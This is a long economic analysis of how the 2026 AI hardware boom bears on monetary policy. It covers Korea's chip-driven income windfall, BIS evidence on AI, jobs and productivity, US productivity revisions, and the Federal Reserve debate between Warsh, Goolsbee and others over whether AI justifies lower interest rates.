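Korea's accounts for 2026 seem to show the same pattern as this table, on a larger scale. In the second quarter the GDP deflator was 21.9% higher than a year earlier, its biggest increase since 1980, according to Money Today's *Second-quarter nominal GNI up 26.4%* (2026). On this measure, export prices rose by 56.6%, while prices of goods and services used in Korea rose by 3.6%, partly because of war in the Middle East. GDP at current prices grew by 26.4%, which leaves real growth of less than 4% after dividing out the deflator.

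| 2026 | Real GDP, change on the quarter | Real income, change on the quarter | Real income, change on the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1.8% | 8.7% | 13.2% |
| Second quarter | 0.6% | 3.7% | 15.6% |
| Third quarter | 1.0% | 3.4% | 18.8% |

South Korea's real income grew 9.4 percentage points more than real GDP over the year to the first quarter, the widest gap since records began in 1960, according to Economist Korea. Xinhua's *S. Korea's real GDP grows 1.0 pct on quarter in Q3* (2026) reports that the third quarter's rise in income was the fastest since 1977.

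Korean factories were making more chips as well as charging more for them. Chips alone supplied about half of Korea's real growth over the year to the third quarter, a Bank of Korea official told reporters (Lee, 2026, *Chip exports drive Korea's Q3 growth to 1%, triple BOK forecast*).

### Which figure should guide the policy rate?

In the example, output is unchanged. If it matched potential output before, the output gap is still zero, and the gain in purchasing power is not in itself a reason to change the policy rate.

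A central bank that mistook the 5% gain for a rise in productivity would think potential output had risen 5% above actual output and, under the Taylor rule, would set its rate 2.5 percentage points too low. Higher export prices do not let anyone produce more per hour. If the bank instead mistook the growth in GDP at current prices for overheating, it would set the rate too high. The GDP deflator would be an especially bad guide. Using it in the Taylor rule in place of domestic prices would have raised the prescribed rate for Korea by 27 percentage points in the second quarter. Some economists want central banks to target GDP at current prices, but that is harder to defend in a country whose main export triples in price.

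Central banks are unlikely to make these mistakes in such a simple form, because real GDP and consumer prices are published alongside the other figures. It is harder to account for the effect of real income on later spending. Suppose the country spends half of its extra income of 25, and a fifth of that spending goes on imports. Demand for domestic production rises by 10, or 2% of GDP, and the Taylor rule adds one percentage point to the policy rate. If companies keep the whole 25 or use it to repay foreign debts, the rule adds nothing. The central bank therefore needs real GDP to judge current slack and real income to forecast future slack.

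Korean households had spent little of the gain by the autumn. Private consumption fell by 0.2% in the third quarter, while real income rose by 3.4%. The Bank of Korea expected this to change. In September it said that where the extra income went would be a main variable in its interest-rate decisions, as 문 reports in *'반도체 착시'에 갇힌 韓 경제··· 소득 폭증, 통화정책 핵심 변수로* (2026). The bank thought profits and tax revenue would reach households after a delay and then push up prices, or might flow into housing. The BIS economists similarly warn that export windfalls could contribute to asset bubbles in some countries.

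In July the Bank of Korea argued that this windfall could raise consumption and investment more than earlier ones did (김, 2026, *한은 "반도체 수출 호황···내수 파급효과 예년보다 커"*). Korea's terms of trade also improved in 2009, 2015–16 and 2020, but mainly because oil and other imports became cheaper. In 2026 oil was expensive, but higher chip prices more than offset it. The argument is plausible, because in 2009 and 2020 imports were cheap during global slumps that also hurt Korean exporters. But three episodes are limited evidence, and none of them involved a boom in a single product.

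The extra income is large enough to affect demand even if Koreans spend only a small part of it. On 29 November the Bank of Korea estimated that companies' chip-related income in 2026 was about 576 trillion won above its past trend, and that this would begin to support domestic demand in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of Korea Ties Excess Semiconductor Value-Added Income to 2027 Demand* (2026). That is more than a fifth of Korea's 2025 GDP. Given the usual lag before rate changes affect spending, a central bank that waited to see this spending would act too late to restrain much of it.

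Forecasters disagree about how much of the money will reach households. The Bank of Korea expects the economy to grow by 4.1% in 2027, while Barclays expects 3.4% and Nomura 2.9% (Lee, 2026, *Global banks split on Korea's 2027 growth outlook*). If potential output is the same in each forecast, the difference between the highest and lowest changes the policy rate implied by the Taylor rule by 0.6 percentage points.

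### A few companies earn most of the gain

One reason for the delay is that so few companies earn the money. Five firms accounted for 43% of Korea's export earnings in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years earlier, according to the July bulletin. Concentration has increased since then. *Korea's export boom masks widening gap between large, small firms* (Jun, 2026) reports that the ten largest exporters had 60.9% of the total in the third quarter, up from 40.5% a year earlier.

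Total exports grew by 72.3% over that year, to $318.6 billion. The ten largest exporters produced about 89% of the increase, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea's export surge tests the limits of geographic diversification* (2026). By subtraction, the other exporters' sales abroad grew by about 13%, which is healthy but far below the overall rate. The number of exporting firms rose by just 0.3%.

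Chip makers' profits can reach households through wages, dividends, taxes and orders to suppliers, but not immediately. In the second quarter, Korean companies' total operating surplus, a measure of profits, was 18.5% higher than in the first, while employees' pay rose by 1.9%. A Bank of Korea official told Money Today that corporate income takes time to reach households and turn into spending, and that results were already improving at chemical companies, vehicle makers, wholesalers and retailers. In late November the bank's governor, Shin Hyun-song, acknowledged that household spending had yet to benefit fully (Lee, 2026, *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%*).

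Averages are therefore less useful than usual. If a central bank sees real income rise by 18.8% and assumes that households will spend their usual share, it will expect a surge in consumption that may arrive late or only in part. If it looks instead at current spending in shops and restaurants, it may conclude that the economy is weak and keep its interest rate too low, given the spending still to come.

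Concentration also makes the gain easier to lose. In the worked example, if export prices fell back to where they started while import prices stayed 5% higher, the country would lose more than its entire gain of 25, even if it produced just as much. According to Jun, the Korea Institute of Finance has warned that reliance on chips leaves the economy vulnerable to changes in AI investment.

Taiwan is similarly dependent. The Korea Times (2026) reports that its national income per person reached $40,585 in 2025, ahead of Korea's, and that a Bank of Korea official credited the chip boom. Aldasoro and colleagues also list Malaysia and Singapore among the exporters whose terms of trade have improved considerably.

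### Countries that buy the equipment

Countries that import AI equipment lose income when its price rises. Suppose a country is the same size as the one in the example, and AI equipment makes up 23% of its imports, as Waugh finds for the United States. If the price rises by 30%, the country pays about 7 more for the same machines, or 1.4% of GDP. The United States would lose less as a share of GDP, because its imports are smaller relative to GDP and it also exports AI-related goods.

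Such a country's investment figures would rise by 7 without any additional servers. If its central bank treated the whole increase as new capacity, it would overestimate future supply and might set its policy rate too low. Households would notice little direct effect unless the shortages also raised the prices of the electronics they buy.

Aldasoro and colleagues report that terms of trade have weakened in countries with better digital infrastructure, partly because imported AI equipment costs more. Their evidence is a chart in the online annex that compares 21 countries' changes in terms of trade between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025 with their scores for digital infrastructure. The scores come from the IMF's AI preparedness index, which has digital infrastructure as one of its four components.

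Like the rest of the index, the score dates from 2023, so it does not measure how many data centres a country has built or how much equipment it has imported since. A well-connected country therefore counts as heavily exposed even if it bought few servers.

With only 21 countries, a few unusual ones can also skew the result. Norway sells oil and gas, and Australia sells iron ore and coal, so their terms of trade depend on prices that have little to do with servers. The annex draws a line through the points but gives no margin of error. The pattern is consistent with the BIS economists' explanation, but changes in energy prices could produce a similar pattern.

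The chart shows even less about exporters. Korea is the only one of the four in the sample, and the data stop just before its windfall. Herald Business reports that Korea was still making a real loss of 1.6 trillion won from changes in trade prices in the last quarter of 2025, but made a gain of 38.7 trillion won in the next quarter. The evidence that exporters gained therefore comes mainly from national accounts such as Korea's, where the gain is clear.

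A separate chart in the bulletin compares export growth in 17 economies, including Korea, Taiwan and Malaysia but not Singapore, and shows that exports of goods with high AI content grew fastest. The chart measures export values, so it doesn't show whether a country shipped more or charged more. It also uses Waugh's classification, which he built for detailed American customs codes. De Soyres and colleagues point out that most international trade data use broader categories that mix AI goods with others. The prices importers paid for servers and chips in each country would be a much better test of the claim about weaker terms of trade, but the bulletin's only price series for AI goods covers American exports.

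## 2023 to 2026: What jobs and productivity figures show

If AI is already increasing what economies can supply, the effect should appear in figures for jobs and output per hour. By November 2026 US unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to *The Employment Situation* (2026) from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the US agency that measures employment and productivity. Output per hour was growing by about 2% a year, close to its average since 1947. A central bank also has to know what is causing such figures, because the appropriate policy rate can differ even when the unemployment rate is the same.

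### Two kinds of unemployment

Suppose AI takes over the work of 100 call-centre staff. If people are cutting back on spending, there may be no vacancies at all. A lower policy rate helps in that case, because firms that sell more hire more. If people are spending freely, other employers may have 100 vacancies, but these may all be for electricians. A lower rate then mainly creates more of those vacancies and pushes up electricians' pay. The call-centre staff stay unemployed until they retrain or find work they can already do, and the natural rate of unemployment is higher in the meantime.

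Vacancies and pay help to tell the two situations apart:

| | Weak demand | Skill mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | Fall as unemployment rises | Stay open as unemployment rises |
| Pay | Slows in most jobs | Rises where workers are scarce |
| Effect of a lower policy rate | Mostly more jobs | Mostly higher pay and prices |

Real cases are often mixed, because people who lose their jobs also spend less.

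### Jobs in industries that employ data scientists

In the July bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues report that US employment grew about 0.8 percentage points less in industries with high exposure to AI than in those with low exposure. They measured exposure by the share of data scientists among an industry's workers. For each quarter, they estimated how employment growth varied with that share, allowing for how many people each industry employed.

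It is unclear whether the gap opened over one year or two. The economists date it from the third quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, but their chart starts in the third quarter of 2024, and its notes use that quarter as the base for both employment and exposure. Their online annex does not resolve the discrepancy. The gap would be 0.4 points a year over two years, or 0.8 points over one. One year seems more likely because the notes describe the calculation itself.

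The measure of exposure is a bigger problem. An industry with many data scientists is probably building or using AI, but AI can also replace people in industries that employ hardly any. Call centres probably count as having little exposure, yet they are one of the few places where the bulletin reports early signs of displacement. Software companies and banks employ many data scientists, but they might be hiring slowly because they hired too many people earlier. The economists' chart starts too late to rule this out, because it doesn't show whether employment in these industries was keeping pace before companies adopted AI.

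Employment in the exposed industries may also have grown more slowly without falling, for example by 0.7% compared with 1.5% in other industries. If the exposed industries employed half of all workers, and nobody they failed to hire found work elsewhere, that gap would raise unemployment by about 0.4 percentage points. The real effect is probably smaller, because many of those people will have taken other jobs.

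### Unemployment in countries prepared for AI

Aldasoro and colleagues also compare countries by their score on the IMF's AI preparedness index. Between 2023 and 2025, unemployment rose by 0.75 percentage points in high-scoring countries and stayed flat in low-scoring ones. The researchers call these figures averages, though their chart plots the median country in each group. Under the version of the Taylor rule that uses unemployment, a 0.75-point rise lowers the policy rate by 0.75 points if weak demand caused all of it, and not at all if the natural rate of unemployment rose by the same amount.

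The index gives equal weight to four things: a country's digital infrastructure, the skills of its workforce and its labour market policies, its innovation and ties to other economies, and its legal and ethical rules. Any of these could affect unemployment without AI. The economists don't list the countries in this chart, but Aldasoro and colleagues list those in a related chart in the annex. In that chart, the low scorers are Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Italy, Portugal and Spain, and the high scorers are Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. If the unemployment chart divides countries in a similar way, it partly compares southern Europe with northern Europe and the English-speaking countries. Spain started with far more unemployment than Germany, so it had more room to reduce it.

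The bulletin's evidence on skill mismatch is the related chart of the Beveridge curve, which plots vacancies against unemployment. The bulletin suggests that AI makes it harder to match the unemployed with vacancies, citing the steeper curve in well-prepared countries. That is hard to reconcile with the annex, where the bulletin's economists link weaker matching to low preparedness.

A steep curve is weak evidence of mismatch. It means vacancies change a lot when unemployment changes a little, as when employers withdraw a fifth of their vacancies but unemployment rises only from 4% to 4.2%. Growing mismatch would leave more vacancies open at the same unemployment rate. In the annex's charts, vacancies in both groups were generally below their 2023 average in 2024 and 2025. Where unemployment also rose, the combination looks more like weak demand than growing mismatch.

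### What companies tell investors

According to the bulletin, nearly 80% of firms indicated in recent earnings calls with investors that they plan to automate more of their production and replace more labour. The figure comes from an unpublished paper by Kansal and Rungcharoenkitkul, which used a language model to analyse the calls. The bulletin does not report the model's error rate.

The category also broadly covers any "actual or potential" reduction in labour because of AI or automation, so a retailer that might one day put robots in its warehouse could count alongside a bank that has already replaced staff with AI. Executives also have a reason to mention savings to shareholders, whether or not they have a plan to achieve them. Aldasoro and colleagues write that displacement has been limited so far and that many firms are still waiting to see how well AI works. The 80% is therefore better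 evidence of what firms hope to do than of how many people they employ.

### The US labour market in 2026

At the FOMC meeting that ended the day after the bulletin came out, participants as a group recognised that AI's effect on the labour market was highly uncertain, according to the Federal Reserve's minutes. A few judged that AI had so far had a limited net effect on employment, because the buildout had created jobs for some workers while AI displaced others. Several noted that the widespread layoffs many had feared had not happened. In these minutes, "a few" and "several" refer to minorities of participants.

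The United States is near the top of the preparedness index, but its labour market has since moved in the opposite direction from the bulletin's finding. Unemployment fell from 4.2% in June to 4.0% in November. Vacancies rose from 7.19 million in August to 7.52 million in September, as the Times of Oman reported in *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Stronger demand would produce both changes. A few months of data from one country cannot disprove a pattern across many countries, but they suggest that AI had not set off a steady rise in American unemployment.

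Pay growth also gives little sign of a general shortage of skills. The BLS's *Employment Cost Index* (2026) shows that private-sector pay and benefits together rose by 3.4% over the year to September. Wages and salaries alone rose by 3.1%, less than prices. If mismatch had pushed the natural rate of unemployment well above 4%, employers across the economy should have been competing harder for workers. The shortages of electricians and engineers that FOMC participants described in July seem to have been too narrow to raise average pay much.

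Some jobs figures were weaker. Payroll employment was flat in November, and 28% of the unemployed had been out of work for at least 27 weeks. The number of unemployed people had fallen by about 0.9 million over the year, but people jobless for less than five weeks accounted for 0.6 million of that drop. Those who had been searching for months had gained less. Some of them may lack the skills that firms want, or firms may be hiring too few people.

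Several FOMC participants thought uncertainty about AI, together with current and expected productivity gains, was keeping both hiring and firing low. If so, AI could affect the labour market without raising unemployment much. A firm that replaces a departing employee with software lays nobody off but has one fewer job opening. Hiring figures, especially for people entering the workforce, might show this before the unemployment rate does.

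### More output from almost the same hours

US businesses outside farming increased output by 3.7% at an annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, while hours worked rose only 0.1%, so productivity grew 3.6%. The increase over the full year to that quarter, a less erratic measure, was 2.1%, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| | Output per hour | Output | Hours |
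|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.1% | 7.6% | 5.4% |
| 2022 | −1.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 2.9% | −0.1% |
| 2025 | 2.1% | 2.5% | 0.4% |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the September edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). When the FOMC described productivity growth as "strong" in its July statement, output per hour had risen by 2.9% over the year to the first quarter. By the second quarter, annual growth had slowed to 2.2%.

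BLS statisticians don't measure productivity directly. They divide an estimate of output, based on the GDP accounts, by an estimate of hours, based mainly on a monthly survey of employers. A revision to either one changes the result:

| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimate | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% | Fewer hours |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% | Less output |
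| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% | More output |

These are annual rates, so even the largest revision, of 1.2 points, changes the level of productivity by only 0.3%. But revisions can accumulate. In the January edition of *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the BLS estimated that productivity had risen by 1.9% over the year to the third quarter of 2025. In September, its estimate for the same period was 2.5%. The estimate rose mainly because of a correction to the payroll survey, which the March edition of *Productivity and Costs* (2026) included. The correction lowered hours in every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 and left output unchanged.

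That one correction made employment growth look weaker and productivity growth look stronger, so a central bank that treated these as two separate signs of slack would have counted the same correction twice.

The productivity growth figure of 3.6% for the third quarter of 2026 is also likely to change. The BLS published it on 5 November, before the 0.9-point upward revision to the quarter's GDP growth that Brown reported. Nonfarm businesses produce about 76% of GDP, so if they produced all the additional output and the estimate of hours worked stays the same, productivity growth will rise to about 4.8% for the quarter and 2.4% for the year.

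### Is AI the cause?

The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked the strong figures for late 2025 to heavy business investment in AI. But Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for about a month, so AI can hardly have started it. Productivity growth was fastest in 2024 and has been slower since, although many more people now use AI and the models are far better. AI could still be contributing, especially if firms are spending hours on preparations that the statistics do not yet count as output.

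The business cycle explains part of the pattern. In 2022 hours grew much faster than output, so productivity fell. Firms that have hired ahead of demand can later expand without adding staff, and in 2024 output rose by 2.9% while hours barely changed. This kind of rebound ends once firms are fully using their staff.

Investment can raise output per hour even if AI makes nobody better at their job. A data centre earns a lot of revenue with few employees, so the average for the economy rises as data centres make up more of it. Total factor productivity, which accounts for the extra equipment, is a better test of whether AI has made work more efficient. The BLS also lists the use of spare capacity, how production is organised, management and workforce skills among the influences on output per hour.

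Estimates of productivity growth also depend on the measure used. Productivity rose by 2.9% in 2025 at nonfinancial corporations and by 2.1% across all nonfarm businesses. The BLS calculates corporate output from the costs and incomes of production, and leaves out banks, insurers and unincorporated firms. The 0.8-point gap is larger than the bulletin's median estimate of what AI might add in a year. A similar gap led Federal Reserve staff to doubt the data in 1996.

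Labour's share of output could also be misread as evidence that machines were replacing workers. It fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That quarter, the price of what businesses produced rose at an annual rate of 7.4%, while labour costs per unit rose by 1.2%. A gap that large increases the share going to profits even if nobody loses a job. In November the BLS reported 53.0% for the third quarter as a new record low, so it must have revised the second-quarter figure upwards.

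Aldasoro and colleagues found that, among 19 countries, those that scored higher on the preparedness index in 2023 tended to have faster productivity growth over the next two years. They take this as a sign that AI's benefits may already be arriving. The index has the same weakness here as in the comparison of unemployment rates. Also, if firms in high-scoring countries cut their least productive jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, unemployment and output per hour would both rise.

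Studies of individual tasks, such as coding, writing and customer support, isolate AI's effect better because researchers can compare people who use it with people who don't. The annex lists several that found sizeable gains, often larger for less experienced workers. But a faster customer-support agent adds to national productivity only if the employer handles more customers or the time saved goes into other useful work.

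### How long it takes to see a new trend

How much productivity growth has picked up depends on the starting year. It averaged 2.4% a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with 1.5% in the business cycle from 2007 to 2019, but starting in 2023 raises the average because productivity fell in 2022. From 2021 to 2025 growth averaged 1.5%, the same as in the earlier cycle. That average is low partly because productivity had already jumped in 2020, when many lower-paid service workers lost their jobs. Measured from the end of 2019, before the pandemic, growth averaged 2.2%.

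A rough calculation shows how many years would settle the question. If annual growth varies randomly around its trend, an average over several years varies less, in proportion to the square root of the number of years. By the usual statistical standard, a change in trend stands out when it is about twice the random variation that remains in the average:

years needed = (2 × typical annual variation ÷ change in trend)²

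| Change in trend | If growth typically varies by 1 point | If it varies as much as in 2021–25 (1.75 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 16 years | 49 years |
| 1 point | 4 years | about 12 years |

The bulletin's median estimate for AI is a change of half a point. The pandemic made 2021 to 2025 unusually erratic, so the middle column is probably the better guide. Its figures are still optimistic, because the calculation assumes that economists know the old trend exactly, and because a real change would pass the test only about half the time after the stated number of years. Quarterly data give more readings, but each is noisier. In 2025, annualized quarterly rates ranged from −0.9% to 5.2%.

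By the same reasoning, if the trend is still 1.5% and growth typically varies by one percentage point, three years averaging 2.4% would happen by chance about 7% of the time. Economists chose those three years after seeing the figures, so this is weaker evidence of a faster trend than it appears. It would be fairly good evidence if they had chosen the years in advance.

Federal Reserve staff took several years to recognise the faster trend in the 1990s, even though they did not wait for statistical proof. Such a delay is a problem for a central bank, whose decisions take up to two years to have their full effect. Suppose it estimates trend growth at 2.4% when the true rate is 1.5%. Its estimate of potential output two years ahead will be 1.8% too high and, under the Taylor rule, it will set its policy rate 0.9 percentage points too low. If it keeps an estimate of 1.5% when the true rate is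 2.4%, the policy rate will be too high by the same amount, unless faster growth has also raised the natural rate of interest.

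## November 2025 to July 2026: The case for lower rates and the comparison with the 1990s

Federal Reserve staff took years to recognise the faster productivity growth of the 1990s, and Kevin Warsh did not want the Fed to be late again. Before he became chairman in May 2026, he argued that AI would hold inflation down, as computers had in Greenspan's time, and that interest rates could therefore be lower. Fed officials who replied mostly agreed that AI might make workers more productive, but doubted that this would lead to lower rates. By June, about half of the FOMC's participants thought the policy rate should be higher by the end of the year.

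### Warsh's argument

In *The Federal Reserve's Broken Leadership*, published in the *Wall Street Journal* in November, former Fed governor Warsh (2025) called AI "a significant disinflationary force" that would raise both productivity and pay. He rejected as "dogma" the idea that inflation comes from an economy growing too fast and workers earning too much, and blamed it instead on a government that spends and prints too much. If he is right, a boom in AI investment is not in itself a reason to raise rates.

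Warsh also made an argument for lower rates that doesn't depend on AI. The Fed still holds many of the bonds it bought in past crises, and he proposed reducing these holdings and lowering interest rates in return. Long-term rates tend to rise when the Fed holds fewer bonds, so a lower policy rate could offset this and leave overall borrowing conditions about the same.

Warsh, who did not mention Greenspan in the article, drew the comparison on 4 December in an interview with Sadi Khan, chief executive of the lender Aven Financial, where he called AI "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes" (GlobeSt, 2026). He said Greenspan had relied on "anecdotes and rather esoteric data" in deciding that rates did not need to rise (*Trump’s Fed chair pick argues there’s one key reason to lower rates*, 2026). Warsh suspected that central banks would face the same decision within a couple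 of years (Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates*). He expected the best companies to do "unimaginable" things with AI within a year, though the gains would take longer to spread (Market Realist's *Trump believes AI can recreate the 1990s economic boom*).

The lags in monetary policy support his argument. If a central bank waits until the gains have spread to most firms, and its rate cut then takes up to two years to work, it will have held the economy back unnecessarily. Warsh's article gives the example of an extra percentage point of annual productivity growth. If the FOMC missed such a gain for two years and spending did not keep up with it, potential output would be 2% higher than the committee thought, and the Taylor rule would imply a policy rate one point lower. If lower costs also reduced inflation by a point, the rule would imply a further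 cut of 1.5 points. The natural rate would have to rise a lot to offset both cuts. Even Roubini (2026), an economist who doubts Warsh's conclusion, accepts that AI could lower the nominal policy rate by reducing inflation while the real rate rises.

The Trump administration made the case more bluntly. In January, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the president wanted a Fed chair with "an open, Greenspan-like mind" and said a productivity boom was possible if the Fed did not put the brakes on, according to *’90s nostalgia seizes the Fed and White House* (Wiseman, 2026). Some supporters of lower rates also claim that cheap borrowing would speed up the boom by encouraging companies to invest more in new technology, and that the faster boom would reduce inflation later.

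Vice chair Philip Jefferson accepted part of the argument. In a speech on 6 February he said strong productivity growth might help bring inflation down to 2%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed’s Jefferson Says Productivity Growth Can Help Curb Inflation* (2026). But he added that a lasting rise in productivity growth would probably raise the neutral rate, at least for a time, according to The Star's *Fed sees AI lifting neutral interest rate* (2026).

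Warsh himself was more cautious at his Senate confirmation hearing in April. He said the Fed needed better data first and should not base its policy on gains that might never arrive, according to Asianet Newsable.

### Goolsbee's reply in numbers

Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee argued that the right response depends on how many people already expect the gains. "The bigger the hype, the more rates would need to rise", he said in early May, according to Kitco (2026). On 8 May he presented simulations at a Hoover Institution conference, and the Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) later explained them in detail.

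In the model, firms use only labour to produce goods, and wages and prices adjust slowly. The central bank follows a Taylor rule, but with a natural rate that changes with the economy instead of Taylor's constant one. Productivity then grows one percentage point a year faster than usual for ten years.

| What people expect | What the central bank does | Inflation | Policy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
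| Normal growth, so each gain is a surprise | Follows the natural rate, which stays the same | Falls | About 0.75 points lower |
| The whole gain | Follows the natural rate, which rises | Falls | About 0.5 points higher |
| The whole gain | Ignores the rise in the natural rate | Rises at first | Higher still |

When the gains are a surprise, pay lags behind productivity, so firms' costs and inflation fall. The central bank cuts rates only because inflation falls, since output in the model rises above potential. When people expect the gains, inflation and output behave almost the same way as long as the bank follows the natural rate. The 1.25-point difference between the two policy rates therefore comes almost entirely from the natural rate, which rises because households want to spend their future income now.

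These figures suggest a rough dividing line between Warsh's view and Goolsbee's. If the effects of surprise and expectation simply add up, the policy rate should stay where it is when people expect about 60% of the gain, and there is room to cut it when they expect less. Nobody measures this share, but the Chicago Fed cites a survey in which the median economist, technology worker and member of the public all expected AI to raise productivity growth significantly within ten years. Axios judged that business leaders take AI's productivity gains for granted more than they ever did the gains of the 1990s. This evidence supports Goolsbee's view, but it does not show that people expect enough, or spend enough in advance, to justify a rate rise.

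Christopher Waller, a Fed governor who shared the panel, objected that such wealth effects are small in practice. Some people dislike changing how much they consume, and others live from one pay cheque to the next and cannot borrow against future income. Economists at the Chicago Fed added both kinds of household to the model and found that the direction of the results did not change, even when 99% of households had no savings, because the remaining 1% still determine the interest rate in the model. But if only one household in a hundred can bring spending forward, it is hard to see how the economy would overheat much, so the finding does not resolve Waller's doubt about the size of the effect.

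### A bigger boom may leave less room for cuts

Fed governor Michael Barr said in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026) that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". He had already raised his estimate of the long-run natural rate modestly in 2025 because of higher productivity. Minneapolis Fed president Neel Kashkari thought AI investment might be driving the neutral rate up, according to Yardeni Research (2026).

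The size of the effect depends on how long the faster growth lasts. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (2026), Alberto Musalem, the president of the St. Louis Fed, explains that a temporary productivity gain mainly lowers costs, which can justify lower rates. A lasting one also raises expected incomes for years, and the extra demand may outweigh the cost savings. Musalem thought the recent gains came largely from ordinary automation and would probably not last long. The difficulty for Warsh is that the more revolutionary AI is, the more likely its gains are to be lasting and widely expected, which weakens the case for low rates in standard models. He would need inflation to fall by more than enough to offset the rise in the natural rate.

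Governor Lisa Cook described how lower rates could still come later. She thought the neutral rate might be higher now because companies were investing before the gains arrived, and might fall once they did or if a larger share of income went to the well-off. She also warned that people who lose their jobs to AI may not add to slack.

### How much evidence is enough?

Musalem asked whether US productivity had moved to a faster trend. His staff used a statistical method that sorts the post-war record into periods of high and low growth, and estimated a 25% probability that the economy was in a high-growth period in the first quarter of 2026. According to figures available in May, productivity growth had slowed to annual rates of 1.6% and 0.8% in the latest two quarters.

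If growth is one point faster in the high period, a central bank that gives that period a 25% probability would add 0.25 points to its estimate of annual growth. After two years, its estimate of potential output would be 0.5% higher, and the Taylor rule would lower the policy rate by 0.25 points. A bank that took Warsh's story seriously would therefore have had room for one small cut, provided that nothing else had changed.

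The Chicago Fed's figures are more favorable to Warsh's case. They show productivity growing by an average of 2.5% a year since 2023, compared with 1.1% from 2011 to 2019. But starting in 2023 makes recent growth look stronger, as it does with the official averages. Economists also disagree about the cause. Wiseman reports that Joe Brusuelas of the consulting firm RSM told clients the 2025 gains came from machines companies had bought when workers were scarce during and after the pandemic. Martin Baily, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Clinton, expected AI's effect to take longer to appear.

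Musalem proposed keeping policy tight until the gains appeared in the data. If they did and inflation eased, the FOMC could lower rates. If they never appeared, the FOMC would at least not have added to inflation. He feared that after years of high inflation, the public might stop believing that the Fed would bring it back to 2%, and that lenders would then demand higher long-term rates, discouraging the investment that supporters of low rates hoped for. He also doubted that cheap credit would do much for AI, and his own bank's economists had found in their model that tighter policy barely slows adoption.

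If Warsh is right, waiting to lower rates would cause some people to lose their jobs unnecessarily. But Greenspan kept real rates high in 1996 and 1997 while he waited for proof, and the boom continued, which suggests that the harm from waiting can be small.

The economist Jai Kedia proposed avoiding the bet. *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform* (Kedia, 2026) argues that Warsh was offering "a forecast dressed as a framework", and compares it with the Fed's mistaken judgement in 2021 that inflation would be temporary. Estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ widely, but Warsh acknowledged little uncertainty. Kedia would have the Fed publish a formula linking its rate to inflation and employment, so that rates would fall automatically if AI raised productivity. This works if the gain is a surprise, but if people expect it and the formula's natural rate is fixed, inflation rises first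 and the bank has to catch up, as in the last row of the table above. To avoid this, someone would still have to estimate how far AI had moved the natural rate.

### The two booms side by side

Computers and chips got cheaper throughout the 1990s, so companies could invest heavily without raising prices for everyone else. In 2026, by contrast, AI companies were buying so much memory that factories had less capacity left to make it for personal devices. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, reports that by October computers and related equipment cost 9.7% more than a year earlier.

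| | 1990s | 2026 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Core consumer price inflation fell from about 3% towards 2% | Core PCE inflation of 3.3% in April, higher than a year earlier | Musalem; Federal Reserve |
| Productivity growth | 0.4% over the year to the third quarter of 1996 as first published, 2.5% after revisions | 2.1% in 2025 | St. Louis Fed; Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Dollar and import prices | Strong dollar and cheap imports | Dollar rose slightly in the spring; Korean export prices up 46.9% in won over the year to May | Anderson and Kliesen; Federal Reserve; Financial News |
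| Energy | Commodity prices fell sharply during the Asian crisis | War in the Middle East pushed energy prices up | Musalem; Federal Reserve |
| Tariffs | Falling | Higher, and raising the prices of goods | Wiseman; Federal Reserve |
| Computers and chips | Getting cheaper | Computers and related equipment up 9.7% in a year | Levin, for 2026 |
| Who paid for the investment | Many companies without profits | Mostly very profitable companies, with growing debts | Barr |
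| Unemployment | 5.1% in August 1996, 3.8% in April 2000 | 4.3% in May | Tran; Wiseman; Federal Reserve |

Warsh's comparison works best for the labour market, which gave less reason for higher rates in 2026 than in 1996. In 1996 unemployment was below the Fed staff's estimate of its natural rate, which is why many of Greenspan's colleagues wanted to raise rates. In June 2026 unemployment was close to most estimates of the natural rate, and many FOMC participants saw no inflationary pressure from jobs or pay.

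The comparison is weaker on productivity. Greenspan inferred hidden productivity gains because pay and profits were rising while inflation stayed low. In 2026 the official figures already showed respectable productivity growth. Pay was rising by 3.4% a year and core prices by 3.3%, so a typical firm could cover nearly all of its pay rises by charging more. Tariffs and energy also raised firms' other costs, so hidden productivity gains are possible, but the pay and price figures don't provide evidence of them.

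Almost all the foreign conditions that helped Greenspan had reversed. Goolsbee argued in late May, according to KELO, that a shock to oil or other supplies makes it more dangerous to count on future productivity, because prices are already rising when people start to spend their expected gains. Warsh's partial answer is that a tariff or an oil shock raises prices once, and a central bank can often ignore it if people do not come to expect more inflation. Chip prices may also fall again, since new memory factories are due to open in 2027 and 2028. These differences mean that AI would have to put much more downward pressure on prices than computers did to bring inflation down, but they do not settle what the policy rate should be.

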